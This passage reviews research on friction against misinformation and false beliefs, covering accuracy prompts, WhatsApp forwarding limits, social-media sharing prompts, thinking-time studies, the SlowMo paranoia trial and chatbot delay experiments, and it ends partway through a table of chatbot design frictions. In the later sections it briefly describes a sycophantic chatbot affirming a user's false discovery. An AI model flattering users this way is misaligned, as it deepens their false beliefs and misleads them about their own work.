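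The studies also differ in what the prompt changed. In the original experiment, it made people more willing to share true headlines, although the researchers had predicted that it would make them less willing to share false ones. The replication, the three similar experiments in the 2021 paper and the pooled analysis all found the predicted pattern. However, the experiments in *Shoves, nudges and combating misinformation* found no reduction in willingness to share false content after an accuracy prompt. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), describes the effect in the pooled analysis as small and absent from some of the experiments. A typical effect of a few hundredths on a 0-to-1 scale is consistent with these mixed results, because a study of several hundred people will often miss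 it.

Roozenbeek and colleagues saw hints that the prompt worked mainly on the first few headlines. The original team checked this in eight experiments with 10,236 people. The effect on discernment was 0.065 for the first four headlines and 0.045 for the rest, so it weakened but lasted through the session. But a session of 20 to 30 headlines is short, and in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, Pennycook and Rand (2022) call for more research on how long the effect lasts and whether people get used to the prompts. The effect of the Twitter ads showed no sign of wearing off during the campaign, but the trial measured sharing only while the ads were running.

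### Whether prompts work for Republicans

The sharpest disagreement was over whether the prompt's effect depends on partisanship. In the replication, the prompt had a significant effect on Democrats but not on Republicans, though the difference between the two groups was not itself significant (p = 0.283). An effect can narrowly reach significance in one group and narrowly miss it in another, so this result doesn't establish that the groups differ. But in two of the original team's 2021 experiments combined, the gain in discernment was also larger for Democrats (0.069) than for Republicans (0.035).

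The two sides then analysed the evidence together. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (2024) pooled 21 studies with 27,828 participants and analysed them in 70 ways, varying, for example, the definition of a conservative and the rules for excluding participants. Prompts improved discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 analyses. Of the analyses that tested for a partisan difference, half found a significant one. The usual prompt, which asks people to rate a single headline, had a stronger effect among Democrats. So prompts work on Republicans in surveys, but the standard version probably works less well on them. The effect of the Twitter ads did not differ significantly between the parties.

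### What prompts do to belief

A person can stop sharing a story without changing their mind about it, and many people who share a false story never believed it. The sharing results above therefore don't show that a prompt made anyone's beliefs more accurate.

*Combating misinformation*, a "megastudy", tested nine interventions on 33,233 Americans in an identical setting. A wide variety of them improved people's ability to tell true headlines from false or misleading ones, both when judging accuracy and when deciding what to share. But the interventions work in different ways. Debunking, for example, tells people that a claim is wrong and why, so the broad improvement in accuracy judgments is no evidence that a content-neutral reminder can improve them.

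Some evidence suggests that caring more about accuracy is not enough to make people better judges of headlines. In *Increasing accuracy motivations using moral reframing does not reduce Republicans’ belief in false news*, researchers presented accuracy to 2,009 conservative Republicans as a matter of patriotism and respect for tradition. Participants then reported valuing accuracy more, but they became no better at rating which headlines were true. Paying people for correct answers has worked better, improving their judgements of headlines in research cited by the psychologists' consensus statement. Most of that gain came from accepting true stories that went against their politics, and less from rejecting false ones that suited them.

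Prompts also seem to fail where false beliefs are more common, as the limited-attention model implies. *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* gave participants ten true and ten false headlines about COVID-19. An accuracy prompt reduced sharing of false claims by 9.4% across the whole sample of more than 34,000 people, according to Lin and colleagues. But according to the consensus statement, the prompt did not improve sharing in countries where people were more inclined to believe misinformation. A 2026 study of Chinese readers, *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, found a similar pattern for individual claims, with people more willing to share a debunked claim when they had just misjudged it as true.

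## Sharing delays, warnings and forwarding limits

An accuracy prompt works only if it makes people think about accuracy. Other kinds of friction act on sharing itself, such as a cap on how many chats can receive a message at once, an extra click, or a warning that appears when someone presses "share". These can reduce the number of copies of a false story even if nobody changes their mind about it. WhatsApp, Twitter and TikTok introduced such measures between 2018 and 2021, and people shared less, according to the companies' own figures. It is much less clear whether people shared or believed fewer false things.

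### How small reductions compound

If each person who receives a rumour passes it on to an average of R people who haven't seen it, one message reaches Rⁿ people in the nth round of forwarding. If R is 2, the tenth round reaches 1,024 people. If friction makes everyone forward 10% less, R falls to 1.8 and the tenth round reaches 357, or 65% fewer. When R starts just above 1, the same cut can stop a rumour that could otherwise keep growing. For example, if R falls from 1.05 to 0.945, the rumour dies out after reaching about 18 people on average, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.945) ≈ 18. These values of R are invented, and this multiplication doesn't apply to a private conversation with a chatbot, which isn't forwarded to other people.

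Data from India suggest how much small differences matter in practice. Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025), in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, used more than five million messages that people in Uttar Pradesh had donated from 5,953 WhatsApp groups. They modelled each message's spread as a tree, in which every group passes the message to b others, through h layers. The total number of groups is then

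1 + b + b² + … + bʰ = (bʰ⁺¹ − 1) ÷ (b − 1).

Liu and colleagues estimated an average of 3.68 branches (b) and 4.86 layers (h) for misinformation, compared with 2.85 and 4.50 for ordinary, unlabelled messages. Misinformation had 29% more branches and 8% more layers, but the formula gives about 770 groups for it, compared with 170 for ordinary messages. After allowing for group sizes, they estimate that harmful messages (misinformation, hate speech and propaganda) reach about five times as many people as ordinary ones.

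That comparison is somewhat unfair, because a fact-checker had labelled only content that was already going viral. Harmful messages reached not quite twice as many people as harmless viral ones. Liu and colleagues also had to infer the trees from a sample of roughly 2% of groups.

Compounding is also limited because people in several groups may receive the same rumour by several routes. Blocking one copy doesn't necessarily keep anyone from seeing it.

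### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp, which Meta owns, encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipients can read them. The company therefore can't single out false ones. But it can limit forwarding because each message carries a hidden counter, according to WABetaInfo, a site that tracks changes to the app. After five forwards in a row, the app labels the message "forwarded many times".

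The limits have tightened in stages:

| Date | Most chats a user could forward a message to at once |
|---|---|
| Before July 2018 | 256 |
| July 2018 (test) | 20, or 5 in India |
| January 2019 | 5 worldwide |
| April 2020 | 1 for messages already forwarded many times, 5 for others |

The Indian limit came after rumours about child abductors set off a series of lynchings. The government had threatened to sue the company, according to Fortune (2018). WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018) instead presents the limits as a way to keep the app private and intimate, and an update from January 2019 reports only that they "significantly reduced" forwarding. In 2022 WhatsApp tested a further limit of one group chat at a time. According to iMore's *WhatsApp is limiting how people forward messages to each other*, this covered any already forwarded message, but The Star's *WhatsApp limits how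 many chat groups messages can be forwarded to* (2022) describes it as covering only those forwarded many times.

In April 2020 WhatsApp reported that its earlier forwarding limits had coincided with a 25% fall in total forwards worldwide. Later that month it announced that highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70% within two weeks of the one-chat limit (AdeO, 2020, *WhatsApp Says Possibility of Forwarded Messages Going Viral Drops by 70%*).

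Neither figure separates true messages from false ones. WhatsApp points out that people also forward helpful information, jokes and prayers, and the limits apply equally to those. The company described no control group, and it introduced the one-chat limit just after forwarding had surged at the start of the pandemic, so some of the 70% fall might have happened anyway. Highly forwarded messages also made up only about 1% of the Indian and Brazilian messages in Garimella and Chauchard's *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024), though each may reach many people.

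### Delay without containment

Researchers outside the company couldn't switch the limits on and off, so they simulated them. Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, built networks from public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. The Indian network had 5,839 groups and 362,739 users. They then ran a model borrowed from epidemiology:

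1. One randomly chosen user starts with a false message.
2. Users who are spreading the message may send it on, with a probability that represents how viral it is, to at most φ groups.
3. Everyone in those groups becomes "exposed".
4. Each exposed user may become "infected", which means that they start spreading the message too.

With both probabilities at 0.1, the message reached the entire network within about 60 steps, whether the forwarding limit φ was 5, 20 or 256. Melo and colleagues report that lower limits slowed the spread by a factor of about ten in their results, and by up to a hundred in their conclusion, where they compare a limit of 5 with the original 256. They conclude that the limits delay misinformation but don't block it.

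The first version of the model almost guarantees that conclusion, because its users never lose interest and the simulation runs until everyone is infected. A limit can only change how long this takes. Real content can disappear before it reaches everyone. In the same data, 80% of the images that appeared at least twice were gone within two days, and a tenfold delay could stop many of them from spreading far.

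Melo and colleagues therefore gave messages a lifetime, after which they expire. With a forwarding limit of five, a message that lasted 100 steps still reached more than half of users. They report this version only for a limit of five, so it doesn't show how many people the lower limit kept from receiving the message. They suggest using the delay to identify a false message and disable its forwarding before most people have passed it on. That would require a way to recognise the message despite the encryption.

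The model also counts forwarding as a sign of belief, although Pennycook and colleagues' surveys suggest that people often share things without believing them.

Real users can evade the limits more easily than simulated ones. The cap applies to each act of forwarding, so a user can forward the same message again to more chats. MIT Technology Review's *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation* (2020) notes that people could still send highly forwarded messages to one chat at a time. Fact-checkers in Brazil told Poynter (2018) that people were saving images and videos to their phones and sending them as new messages, which removed the "forwarded" label. Poynter (2019) also recounts Brazilian press reports that companies sent bulk political messages during the 2018 election, and that activists may have used illegally acquired phone lists and foreign phone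 chips.

These workarounds also make the company's figures harder to interpret. If someone saves a video and sends it afresh, it no longer counts as highly forwarded, even though just as many people may see it. In *Don't Break the Chain*, Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024) examined about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil and looked for copies of content that WhatsApp had flagged as forwarded many times. Of those copies, 59% lacked the flag. A 70% fall in flagged messages could therefore overstate the fall in viral content, although the study doesn't show how much of the reported fall came from evasion.

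### Prompts at the moment of sharing

Twitter and TikTok could see what their users posted, so they could interrupt particular posts. Two of their four best-known prompts were tested with a control group, but neither test was on posts that fact-checkers had found to be false.

The first was a prompt that asked users to reconsider a reply when software detected offensive language in it. They could send the reply, edit it or delete it. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico's *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021) reports a six-week randomised experiment on this prompt. According to Twitter, users cancelled 9% of the replies that triggered the prompt and revised 22%, but only 37% of the revisions were less offensive. So users withdrew or toned down about 17 of every 100 of these replies and sent 69 unchanged. The group that saw prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than the control group.

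Users also wrote fewer offensive tweets later on, which suggests that the prompt did more than catch individual outbursts. MPR News' *Want to send a mean tweet?* (2021) reports an earlier company figure of an 11% fall in offensive replies after people first saw a prompt. But users can usually recognise an insult when they reread it, whereas a false claim they believe will still look true to them.

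TikTok's notice targeted misinformation more directly. In February 2021, the app began putting a banner on videos whose claims fact-checkers couldn't confirm or refute. Anyone who tried to share one saw a second warning and had to choose between "cancel" and "share anyway". *How behavioral science reduced the spread of misinformation on TikTok*, by Irrational Labs, which helped design the notice, reports 24% fewer shares than in a control group. Likes fell by 7%, according to Gina Hernandez, a product manager at TikTok.

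However, TikTok removed videos that fact-checkers had found to be false (Axios, *TikTok will prompt users when videos are flagged as misleading*, 2021), so the 24% refers to unverified videos, some of which may have been true. The notice also combined a pause with information about the video, and the published figures don't separate their effects.

The evidence for Twitter's prompt to read articles before sharing them is weaker. In June 2020, Twitter began asking Android users who were about to retweet an unopened article whether they wanted to open it first (Nieman Lab, 2020). In September, Twitter announced that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and that people opening articles before retweeting had increased by 33% (Neowin, 2020). Twitter mentioned no control group in the announcement and gave no figure for false news. Masters of Media's *Call to think* (2020)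 points out that Twitter also couldn't tell whether someone had already read the article on another device, or had opened it and closed it at once.

### Less sharing, but no more careful

In October 2020, shortly before the American presidential election, Twitter changed its retweet button to prompt people to add a comment. Twitter (2020) reported that plain retweets fell by 23% and quote tweets, which include a comment, rose by 26%. The two combined fell by 20%. Twitter argued that the change had slowed the spread of misleading information by reducing sharing in general.

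The prompt didn't seem to make people more thoughtful, since 45% of the additional quote tweets contained a single word. Twitter restored the old button in December. The company again mentioned no control group, and an election is an unusual time to compare one week's sharing with another's.

An independent study, Ershov and Morales's *Sharing News Left and Right* (2024), gives a better idea of what people stopped sharing. It analysed more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets and found that the outlets' retweets fell by over 15% on average after the change. The fall was no larger, and if anything smaller, for outlets that outside organisations rated as less factual. Retweets of liberal outlets fell by around 20% and those of conservative outlets by only 5%, apparently because conservative users more often ignored the prompt. College football teams' tweets were also less affected in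 Republican counties. The friction therefore reduced sharing without improving sharing discernment, at least to the extent that an outlet's reputation indicates whether a story is true.

A randomised experiment appears to contradict this. Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023), in *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth*, showed 3,501 American Twitter users two true and two false political tweets and asked whether they wanted to share one. Without any intervention, 28% shared a false tweet and 30% a true one. The other groups differed from this baseline as follows:

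| Intervention | False tweets (percentage points) | True tweets (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| An extra click to confirm | −3.6 | no effect |
| A warning that false news is circulating | −11.5 | +8.1 |
| A link to a fact-check of the false tweets | −13.6 | −7.8 |
| Rating the tweets' accuracy and political slant first | −14.1 | no effect |

Of the four interventions, the extra click is the closest to pure friction, and it seems to have reduced sharing only of false content. But if the five groups were of similar size, each had about 700 people, and the margin of error on a difference between two of them would be nearly five percentage points. The result is therefore compatible with a small fall in sharing of both true and false content, as on Twitter itself. The larger effects came from interventions that gave people something to think about. Similarly, *Friction Interventions to Curb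 the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023) cites experiments in which people who had to explain why a headline was true or false became less willing to share false ones.

Guriev and colleagues also asked participants how accurate they thought the tweets were, and used a statistical model to divide each intervention's effect into three parts: changes in how true or partisan a tweet seemed, greater concern for one's reputation for accuracy, and the added nuisance of sharing. The first contributed almost nothing, even when participants had a fact-check available. People shared fewer false tweets mainly because of the other two.

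### Fewer rumours, but similar beliefs

Friction on sharing might still improve beliefs indirectly, by keeping false stories away from people who would have believed them. *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, by Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, reports a field experiment that tested this in Brazil before the 2022 presidential election. The experiment reduced participants' exposure to images and videos on WhatsApp. It involved more than 700 users of the app, according to New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP). This is a much stronger intervention than a forwarding limit, which leaves people free to open whatever they receive.

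Participants saw significantly fewer of the widely circulating false rumours, but the accuracy of their beliefs, their political polarisation and their well-being did not change significantly. One summary of the study, *Deactivation Experiment*, describes the first result as a fall in how many rumours people recalled, which is an imperfect measure of how many they saw.

Ventura and colleagues regard the result as consistent with older theories that mass media have only minimal effects on what people think. Other explanations are possible. The intervention lasted only for the weeks before the vote, when many people had probably made up their minds about the candidates, and participants could still hear rumours from friends or see them on other platforms. A study of this size could also have missed a small improvement in the accuracy of participants' beliefs.

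## Whether slower thinking weakens false beliefs

Besides limiting how far a claim spreads, friction might change how people judge it. Much of the research starts from dual-process theory, which distinguishes quick intuition from slow, effortful deliberation. If false beliefs come from hasty intuition, giving people more time to think might weaken those beliefs. In experiments, hurrying people makes them believe more false claims, but whether extra thought helps depends on what they already know and what they think about.

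### Judging headlines with and without time to think

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, asked 1,012 people online whether 16 political headlines from social media, half of them false, described real events. Most participants judged each headline twice. For the first answer, they had seven seconds, the average reading time in a pretest, and had to remember a pattern of five dots while they read. They then saw the headline again and could take as long as they liked. A comparison group answered once, with no time limit.

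With time to think, participants believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones. The odds of calling a true headline accurate, relative to the odds for a false one, rose by about 43% (a log-odds coefficient of 0.36, and e^0.36 ≈ 1.43). Participants were more inclined to believe headlines that suited their politics, but time to think did not strengthen this tendency. *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (2026) found a similar effect in daily life. Participants judged current headlines on their phones, and a seven-second limit made false news seem more accurate without changing their ratings of true news.

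These experiments compare hurried thinking with ordinary thinking, whereas a chatbot delay would add time to ordinary thinking. Bago and colleagues' comparison group gives little reason to expect much benefit from that extra time. People who judged political headlines twice, the first time in a hurry, were no better overall at telling true from false than people who answered once at their own pace (p = 0.74). In a separate test with politically neutral headlines, those who answered twice were slightly worse (p = 0.018), apparently because they stuck to their hasty first answers.

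### Why repetition makes a claim seem true

People rate a claim as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people take this ease, called fluency, as a sign of truth. Fluency can override what they know. As Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) explain, if a claim feels true and no alternative comes to mind, people may never do the harder thinking that would show it to be false. Another theory is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the ideas in a claim, so they seem to fit together.

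*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correction for publication bias, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. The effect was no weaker when the repeated statement was paraphrased. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021), people saw statements up to 27 times, and more repetitions made the statements seem truer.

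Chatbots also repeat claims, for instance when they summarise what the user just wrote. But the experiments used trivia, headlines and advertising claims, so they don't show how much people's confidence rises when a chatbot restates their own idea.

Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* (2020), tested a way to prevent the effect. Participants first read a list of statements that included falsehoods such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard". Some rated how interesting each statement was, and others rated how true it was. Everyone then rated the truth of a longer list that mixed the old statements with new ones. In the third of four experiments, the researchers also quizzed the 68 participants to find out which facts they knew. The average truth ratings for false statements, from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true), were:

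| First task | Participant knew the fact? | Repeated statements | New statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate interest | Yes | 2.95 | 2.66 |
| Rate truth | Yes | 2.32 | 2.44 |
| Rate interest | No | 4.07 | 3.93 |
| Rate truth | No | 4.02 | 3.87 |

Judging truth at the start removed the effect of repetition when participants knew the fact, but made almost no difference when they didn't. In the first experiment, people spent longer rating truth (5.6 seconds per statement) than interest (4.1 seconds), but the extra time is unlikely to explain the benefit. If time or a more sceptical mood had protected them, it should have helped with unfamiliar statements too. More time with a claim may just make it more familiar. Ye and colleagues found a larger repetition effect in studies that first showed each statement for more than five seconds, though this result weakened under different assumptions about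 missing data.

Other studies support the benefit of judging truth early. In the pooled data, the repetition effect was 0.10 standard deviations after an initial truth judgement and 0.42 after an unrelated task. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* reports a similar reduction for news headlines. How long the protection lasts is less clear. Brashier and colleagues still found it after two days, but Ye and colleagues conclude that it disappears around then.

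An ordinary accuracy prompt asks about one unrelated headline, whereas these participants judged every statement. A chatbot could ask "How likely do you think this is?" whenever a user makes a new claim. That might help someone who has half-forgotten some school physics, but it would probably do less for a user whose earthquake formula is new, because they don't already know a fact that contradicts it. Telling people that a claim is false has a stronger effect. In studies that told participants a statement was false when they first encountered it, repeated statements on average seemed less true than new ones.

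### When reflection strengthens an existing belief

Some researchers think deliberation can make false beliefs harder to correct. In *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, Kahan (2013) found that the people who scored highest on a test of reflective thinking were the most likely to judge evidence in line with their politics. He argues that people benefit from holding beliefs that show loyalty to their group, and that better reasoners are better at defending those beliefs. He adds in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* that the best reasoners are the most polarised over climate change and gun control.

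The best-known evidence for this view comes from a later experiment by Kahan and colleagues in which people interpreted a table of results from a fictitious study. The obvious reading was wrong. To take invented numbers, suppose crime fell in 200 of 300 cities that banned handguns and in 80 of 100 that didn't. The ban seems to work if one compares 200 with 80, but crime fell in 67% of cities with a ban and 80% of those without. People who were good with numbers usually found the right answer, but when it went against their politics, they did no better than anyone else.

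*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) repeated the test with 2,355 Americans and five political topics. Participants showed a political bias, as they were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. But numerical skill helped just as much when the answer was unwelcome (p = 0.94 for the difference). Stagnaro and colleagues list one earlier replication that succeeded, six that failed and three with mixed results. The question isn't fully settled, since the headline study on early truth judgements found more political bias among more reflective people.

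All these studies compare people of differing ability, who may also differ in what they know. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, instead varied how much participants could think. Some read arguments about climate change with a 28-second limit and a dot pattern to remember, and others read them without either. Time to think increased the influence of people's existing beliefs about the climate, but not the influence of party loyalty. Among people who accepted human-caused climate change, agreement with arguments against it was about 8 points lower with time to think. Among those who denied it, agreement with these arguments was 13 points higher in one study and 10 points higher in the other.

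Bago and colleagues point out that it can be rational for someone confident of a view to distrust an argument against it. But if the view is false, the same reasoning makes the person less likely to correct it. Extra thought made the most difference with unfamiliar arguments, which people needed time to compare with their existing beliefs.

*Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?* (2022), by the same researchers, complicates this account. In a study of 1,028 people, thinking time made no difference to how they judged well-known theories, such as the claim that the Royal Family had Princess Diana killed. In a second study, with 1,000 people and less familiar theories, thinking time did help them tell official explanations from conspiratorial ones. The benefit appeared among the quarter of participants most inclined to believe in conspiracies and the quarter least inclined, but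 not among those in between. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs replication. Thinking time also didn't significantly help with arguments that merely cast doubt on the official account, such as a list of unexplained details about the car crash.

This suggests that timing matters for belief escalation. Early in a conversation, a user who thinks there is a 10% chance that their earthquake formula works may use a pause to remember how often amateur predictions fail. Once they are 85% confident, they may use the same pause to think of reasons seismologists would ignore a real discovery.

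### Explaining a mechanism and considering the opposite

Friction can also direct people's thinking with a specific question. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues asked people to explain step by step how a policy they had an opinion on, such as a carbon trading scheme, would produce its effects. Participants then rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions. Listing reasons for their position did not moderate it.

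The change in opinion has not replicated well. In 2021, Crawford and Ruscio published three preregistered replications in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*. People were again less sure they understood a policy after explaining it, but their positions stayed as extreme as before. A user who tries to explain how their formula predicts earthquakes might similarly find gaps in the explanation but still believe in the formula. A chatbot adds a further problem, because the user can ask it to fill the gaps.

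Lord, Lepper and Preston tested a more specific instruction, "consider the opposite", in *Considering the Opposite* (1984). Students who supported or opposed the death penalty read about one study that suggested executions deter murder and another that suggested they don't. People in this situation usually find more faults in the study they dislike and end up holding their original view more strongly. Telling students to be as objective and unbiased as possible did not prevent this. The bias largely disappeared among students who were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

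Both instructions called for careful thought, but only "consider the opposite" told students what to think about. In a chatbot, an equivalent question would be "If the formula had missed three of the last four earthquakes, would you have counted that as evidence against it?" However, the students were weighing evidence on a public controversy, and the experiment measured their judgements immediately. The experiment therefore shows that the instruction can stop mixed evidence from strengthening a belief, but not that it can dislodge a false belief someone has built up over weeks.

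### Jumping to conclusions and delusions

Clinical research has also studied delusions, which are much firmer beliefs. People with delusions often reach decisions on little evidence, a tendency called jumping to conclusions. Psychologists usually measure it with the beads task. One jar contains 85 black beads and 15 red ones, and another contains the reverse. The researcher shows beads from one hidden jar, one at a time, until the participant is sure which jar it is. Deciding after two beads or fewer usually counts as jumping to conclusions, according to *Rationale and protocol for a systematic review and meta-analysis*. *Assessing Impulsivity in Humans and Rodents* cites a meta-analysis which found that people with psychosis needed fewer beads than healthy people, and that those with delusions needed fewer than those without.

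Deciding after two beads can be reasonable. When the jars are split 85:15, two black beads make the odds on the mostly black jar (85 ÷ 15)² ≈ 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. In a harder version, where the jars are split 60:40, the same two beads give odds of only 2.25 to 1, or 69%.

Haste may also be less common among people who are only prone to delusions than among patients who have them. *Jumping to Conclusions Style along the Continuum of Delusions* (So and Kwok, 2015) compared 28 patients with delusions, 35 delusion-prone people who were not patients and 32 people who were neither. The patients decided fastest in both versions of the task, but the delusion-prone group was no hastier than the third group. The groups were small, but the result is a reason not to assume that chatbot users without a diagnosis develop false beliefs because they think too fast.

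### The SlowMo trial

SlowMo is a therapy for paranoia that teaches people to notice fast thinking and slow down. Garety, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of SlowMo, a Blended Digital Therapy Targeting Reasoning, on Paranoia*, tested it on 361 people in Britain who had a psychotic disorder and had experienced distressing paranoia for at least three months. The researchers randomly assigned half to usual care, typically antipsychotic drugs and contact with a mental health worker. The other half received usual care plus eight individual sessions with a psychologist over 12 weeks. They used an app with animated stories and games in the sessions, and a phone app to practise in daily life. Four in five completed every session.

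The trial's main outcome was self-reported paranoia after 24 weeks, on a scale from 32 to 160. Both groups began at about 105. At 24 weeks the average was 81.7 with SlowMo and 86.3 without it. After statistical adjustment the difference was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 10.8, p = 0.06). Garety and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. At 12 weeks, just after the therapy ended, the difference was 8.1 points and statistically significant (p = 0.005).

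Several other measures showed more lasting benefits. The table gives effect sizes in standard deviations, and every difference is statistically significant except the main outcome:

| Measure | 12 weeks | 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported paranoia, total score | 0.30 | 0.20 (main outcome) |
| Self-reported persecution | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Delusions, rated by an assessor | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Conviction in the delusion, rated by an assessor | 0.31 | 0.43 |
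| Self-rated possibility of being mistaken | 0.29 | 0.28 |

With so many measures, a few would probably reach significance by chance. But the assessors mostly didn't know who had received SlowMo, and the effect on their overall rating of delusions at 24 weeks would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. This result is some of the best evidence that an intervention built around slower thinking can weaken entrenched false beliefs.

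Slower decisions don't seem to explain SlowMo's effect on paranoia, since jumping to conclusions on the beads task barely changed. Participants did become more flexible about their beliefs. Before treatment, the SlowMo group put the chance that they were mistaken about their paranoid belief at 35% on average. After 12 weeks they put it at 49%, compared with 40% under usual care. In a statistical analysis, this change accounted for about 40% of the therapy's effect on paranoia at 12 weeks and 56% at 24 weeks. A reduction in worry accounted for a similar share. But admitting that a belief might be mistaken is close to holding it less firmly, so the greater flexibility may be part of the improvement rather than its cause.

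The therapy also changed what people thought about. *SlowMo therapy, a new digital blended therapy for fear of harm* analysed what 140 patients had recorded in the app. Almost all entered worries about persecution, and 76% entered a specific, safer alternative to a worry. Someone who feared that strangers on a bus were laughing at them might write that the strangers had probably heard a joke. Patients also spent an average of about eight and a half hours with a therapist, while the usual-care group received no equivalent attention. But an earlier, shorter version outperformed an active control treatment, which suggests that attention alone doesn't explain the benefit. A chatbot that makes users wait a minute would not provide the alternative explanations or the time with a therapist.

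### Making people think before they accept an AI's advice

Researchers who study AI-assisted decisions have tried to keep people from accepting a computer's advice without thinking. They call their methods cognitive forcing, a term from medicine, where such techniques make doctors stop and reconsider a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three kinds of forcing. In the study, 199 people chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, and a simulated AI gave advice that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide for themselves before they saw the advice, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait for it.

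Cognitive forcing made people less likely to follow wrong advice than showing them the advice with an explanation did, but they still sometimes followed it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Cognitive forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

The experiment measured one-off decisions with a correct answer, and the AI's mistakes did not depend on what the participant believed. In a delusional spiral, the false claim often comes from the user. Asking for the user's own answer first could therefore backfire by giving a sycophantic chatbot an opinion to agree with.

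## Slowing the chatbot down: delays, breaks and time limits

A chatbot company can slow a conversation by delaying each reply, giving the user a task, suggesting a break, or ending the session after a set time. Extra time alone doesn't weaken a false belief, so these measures help only if they lead users to reconsider the belief or stop chatting sooner. Two experiments from 2026 tested delays and added tasks on people using a chatbot for ordinary writing and advice. Several American states have passed laws requiring reminders or time limits.

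### A wait before each reply

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) studied how people perceive chatbot delays. They gave 240 American adults a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o and randomly set its latency to 2, 9 or 20 seconds. During the wait, the screen showed only a pulsing cursor. Once a reply began, its text appeared at the same speed for everyone. About half the participants did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan. The others did advice tasks, such as improving a message to a friend who was thinking of becoming a full-time artist.

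Longer waits didn't significantly change how many prompts people sent, or how often they edited prompts or copied the chatbot's text. The type of task mattered more, with people sending an average of 6.2 prompts for creative tasks and 5.1 for advice. If a delay is meant to work by making people give up sooner, 20 seconds seems too short, at least for people paid to finish a task.

People did rate the replies as more thoughtful after longer waits, giving them 5.76 on a scale from 1 to 7 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20 seconds. They also found replies more useful after 9 seconds (6.44) than after 2 (6.19). The same model wrote all the replies, so the longer waits made them seem better without improving them.

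Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Tan and colleagues link this to the effort heuristic, people's habit of judging quality by how much work seems to have gone into something. Only five of the 140 described using the time productively, for example to plan their next question.

A delay could therefore make a false affirmation more credible. If a user asks whether their earthquake formula is groundbreaking and the chatbot says yes after 20 seconds, the user may assume it checked the formula carefully. In the earlier odds example, each affirming reply would then multiply the user's odds by more than 1.3.

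Tan and colleagues did not test this. Their tasks involved no false claims, and they didn't ask what participants believed before and after. People's trust in the chatbot's information did not differ significantly between the three waits, though trust in help with a slogan may be a poor guide to trust in praise for a discovery. The gain in thoughtfulness was only a third of a point. The researchers also excluded 63 people whose typical wait ran more than 20% over the assigned time, which makes the randomized comparison less reliable. They cite earlier research in which people judged slower algorithmic advice more accurate or trustworthy, but also evidence that delays can help people tell correct advice from incorrect.

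Some commercial chatbots display a "thinking" label while the user waits, which may strengthen the impression of careful thought. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, can already take 20 seconds, so users might not recognise an artificial delay as a chance to reflect. Tan and colleagues warn that a delay that imitates reasoning can be deceptive, and that novices may be especially likely to overtrust slow replies. They recommend telling users when a wait is deliberate, or letting them control it. They also suggest asking users a question during the wait, such as what they expect the answer to include.

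### Giving the user something to do

A question during the wait gives the user a task as well as time to do it. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) compared six ways of adding work to each exchange. Each of the 24 participants wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power: one with each of the six designs, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with no AI.

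After each paragraph, participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they felt that the writing was their own. The average was 2.00 with the ordinary chatbot, and people sent it an average of 2.13 prompts. The table shows how the six designs compared:

| Design | How it works | Change in ownership | Average prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elenchus | The chatbot replies only with questions | +2.25 | 3.42 |
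| Think Multiplier | Prompts need at least 20 words, and replies are about half as long as the prompt | +1.92 | 3.38 |
| Less is More | Each reply is one sentence | +1.38 | 6.04 |
| Timer Lockout | The reply is visible for 15 seconds at a time | +1.21 | no increase |
| User Echo | The user drafts an answer, then the chatbot comments and adds to it | +1.04 | 3.46 |
| Hold Reveal | The user holds down four keys to see the reply | +1.00 | no increase |

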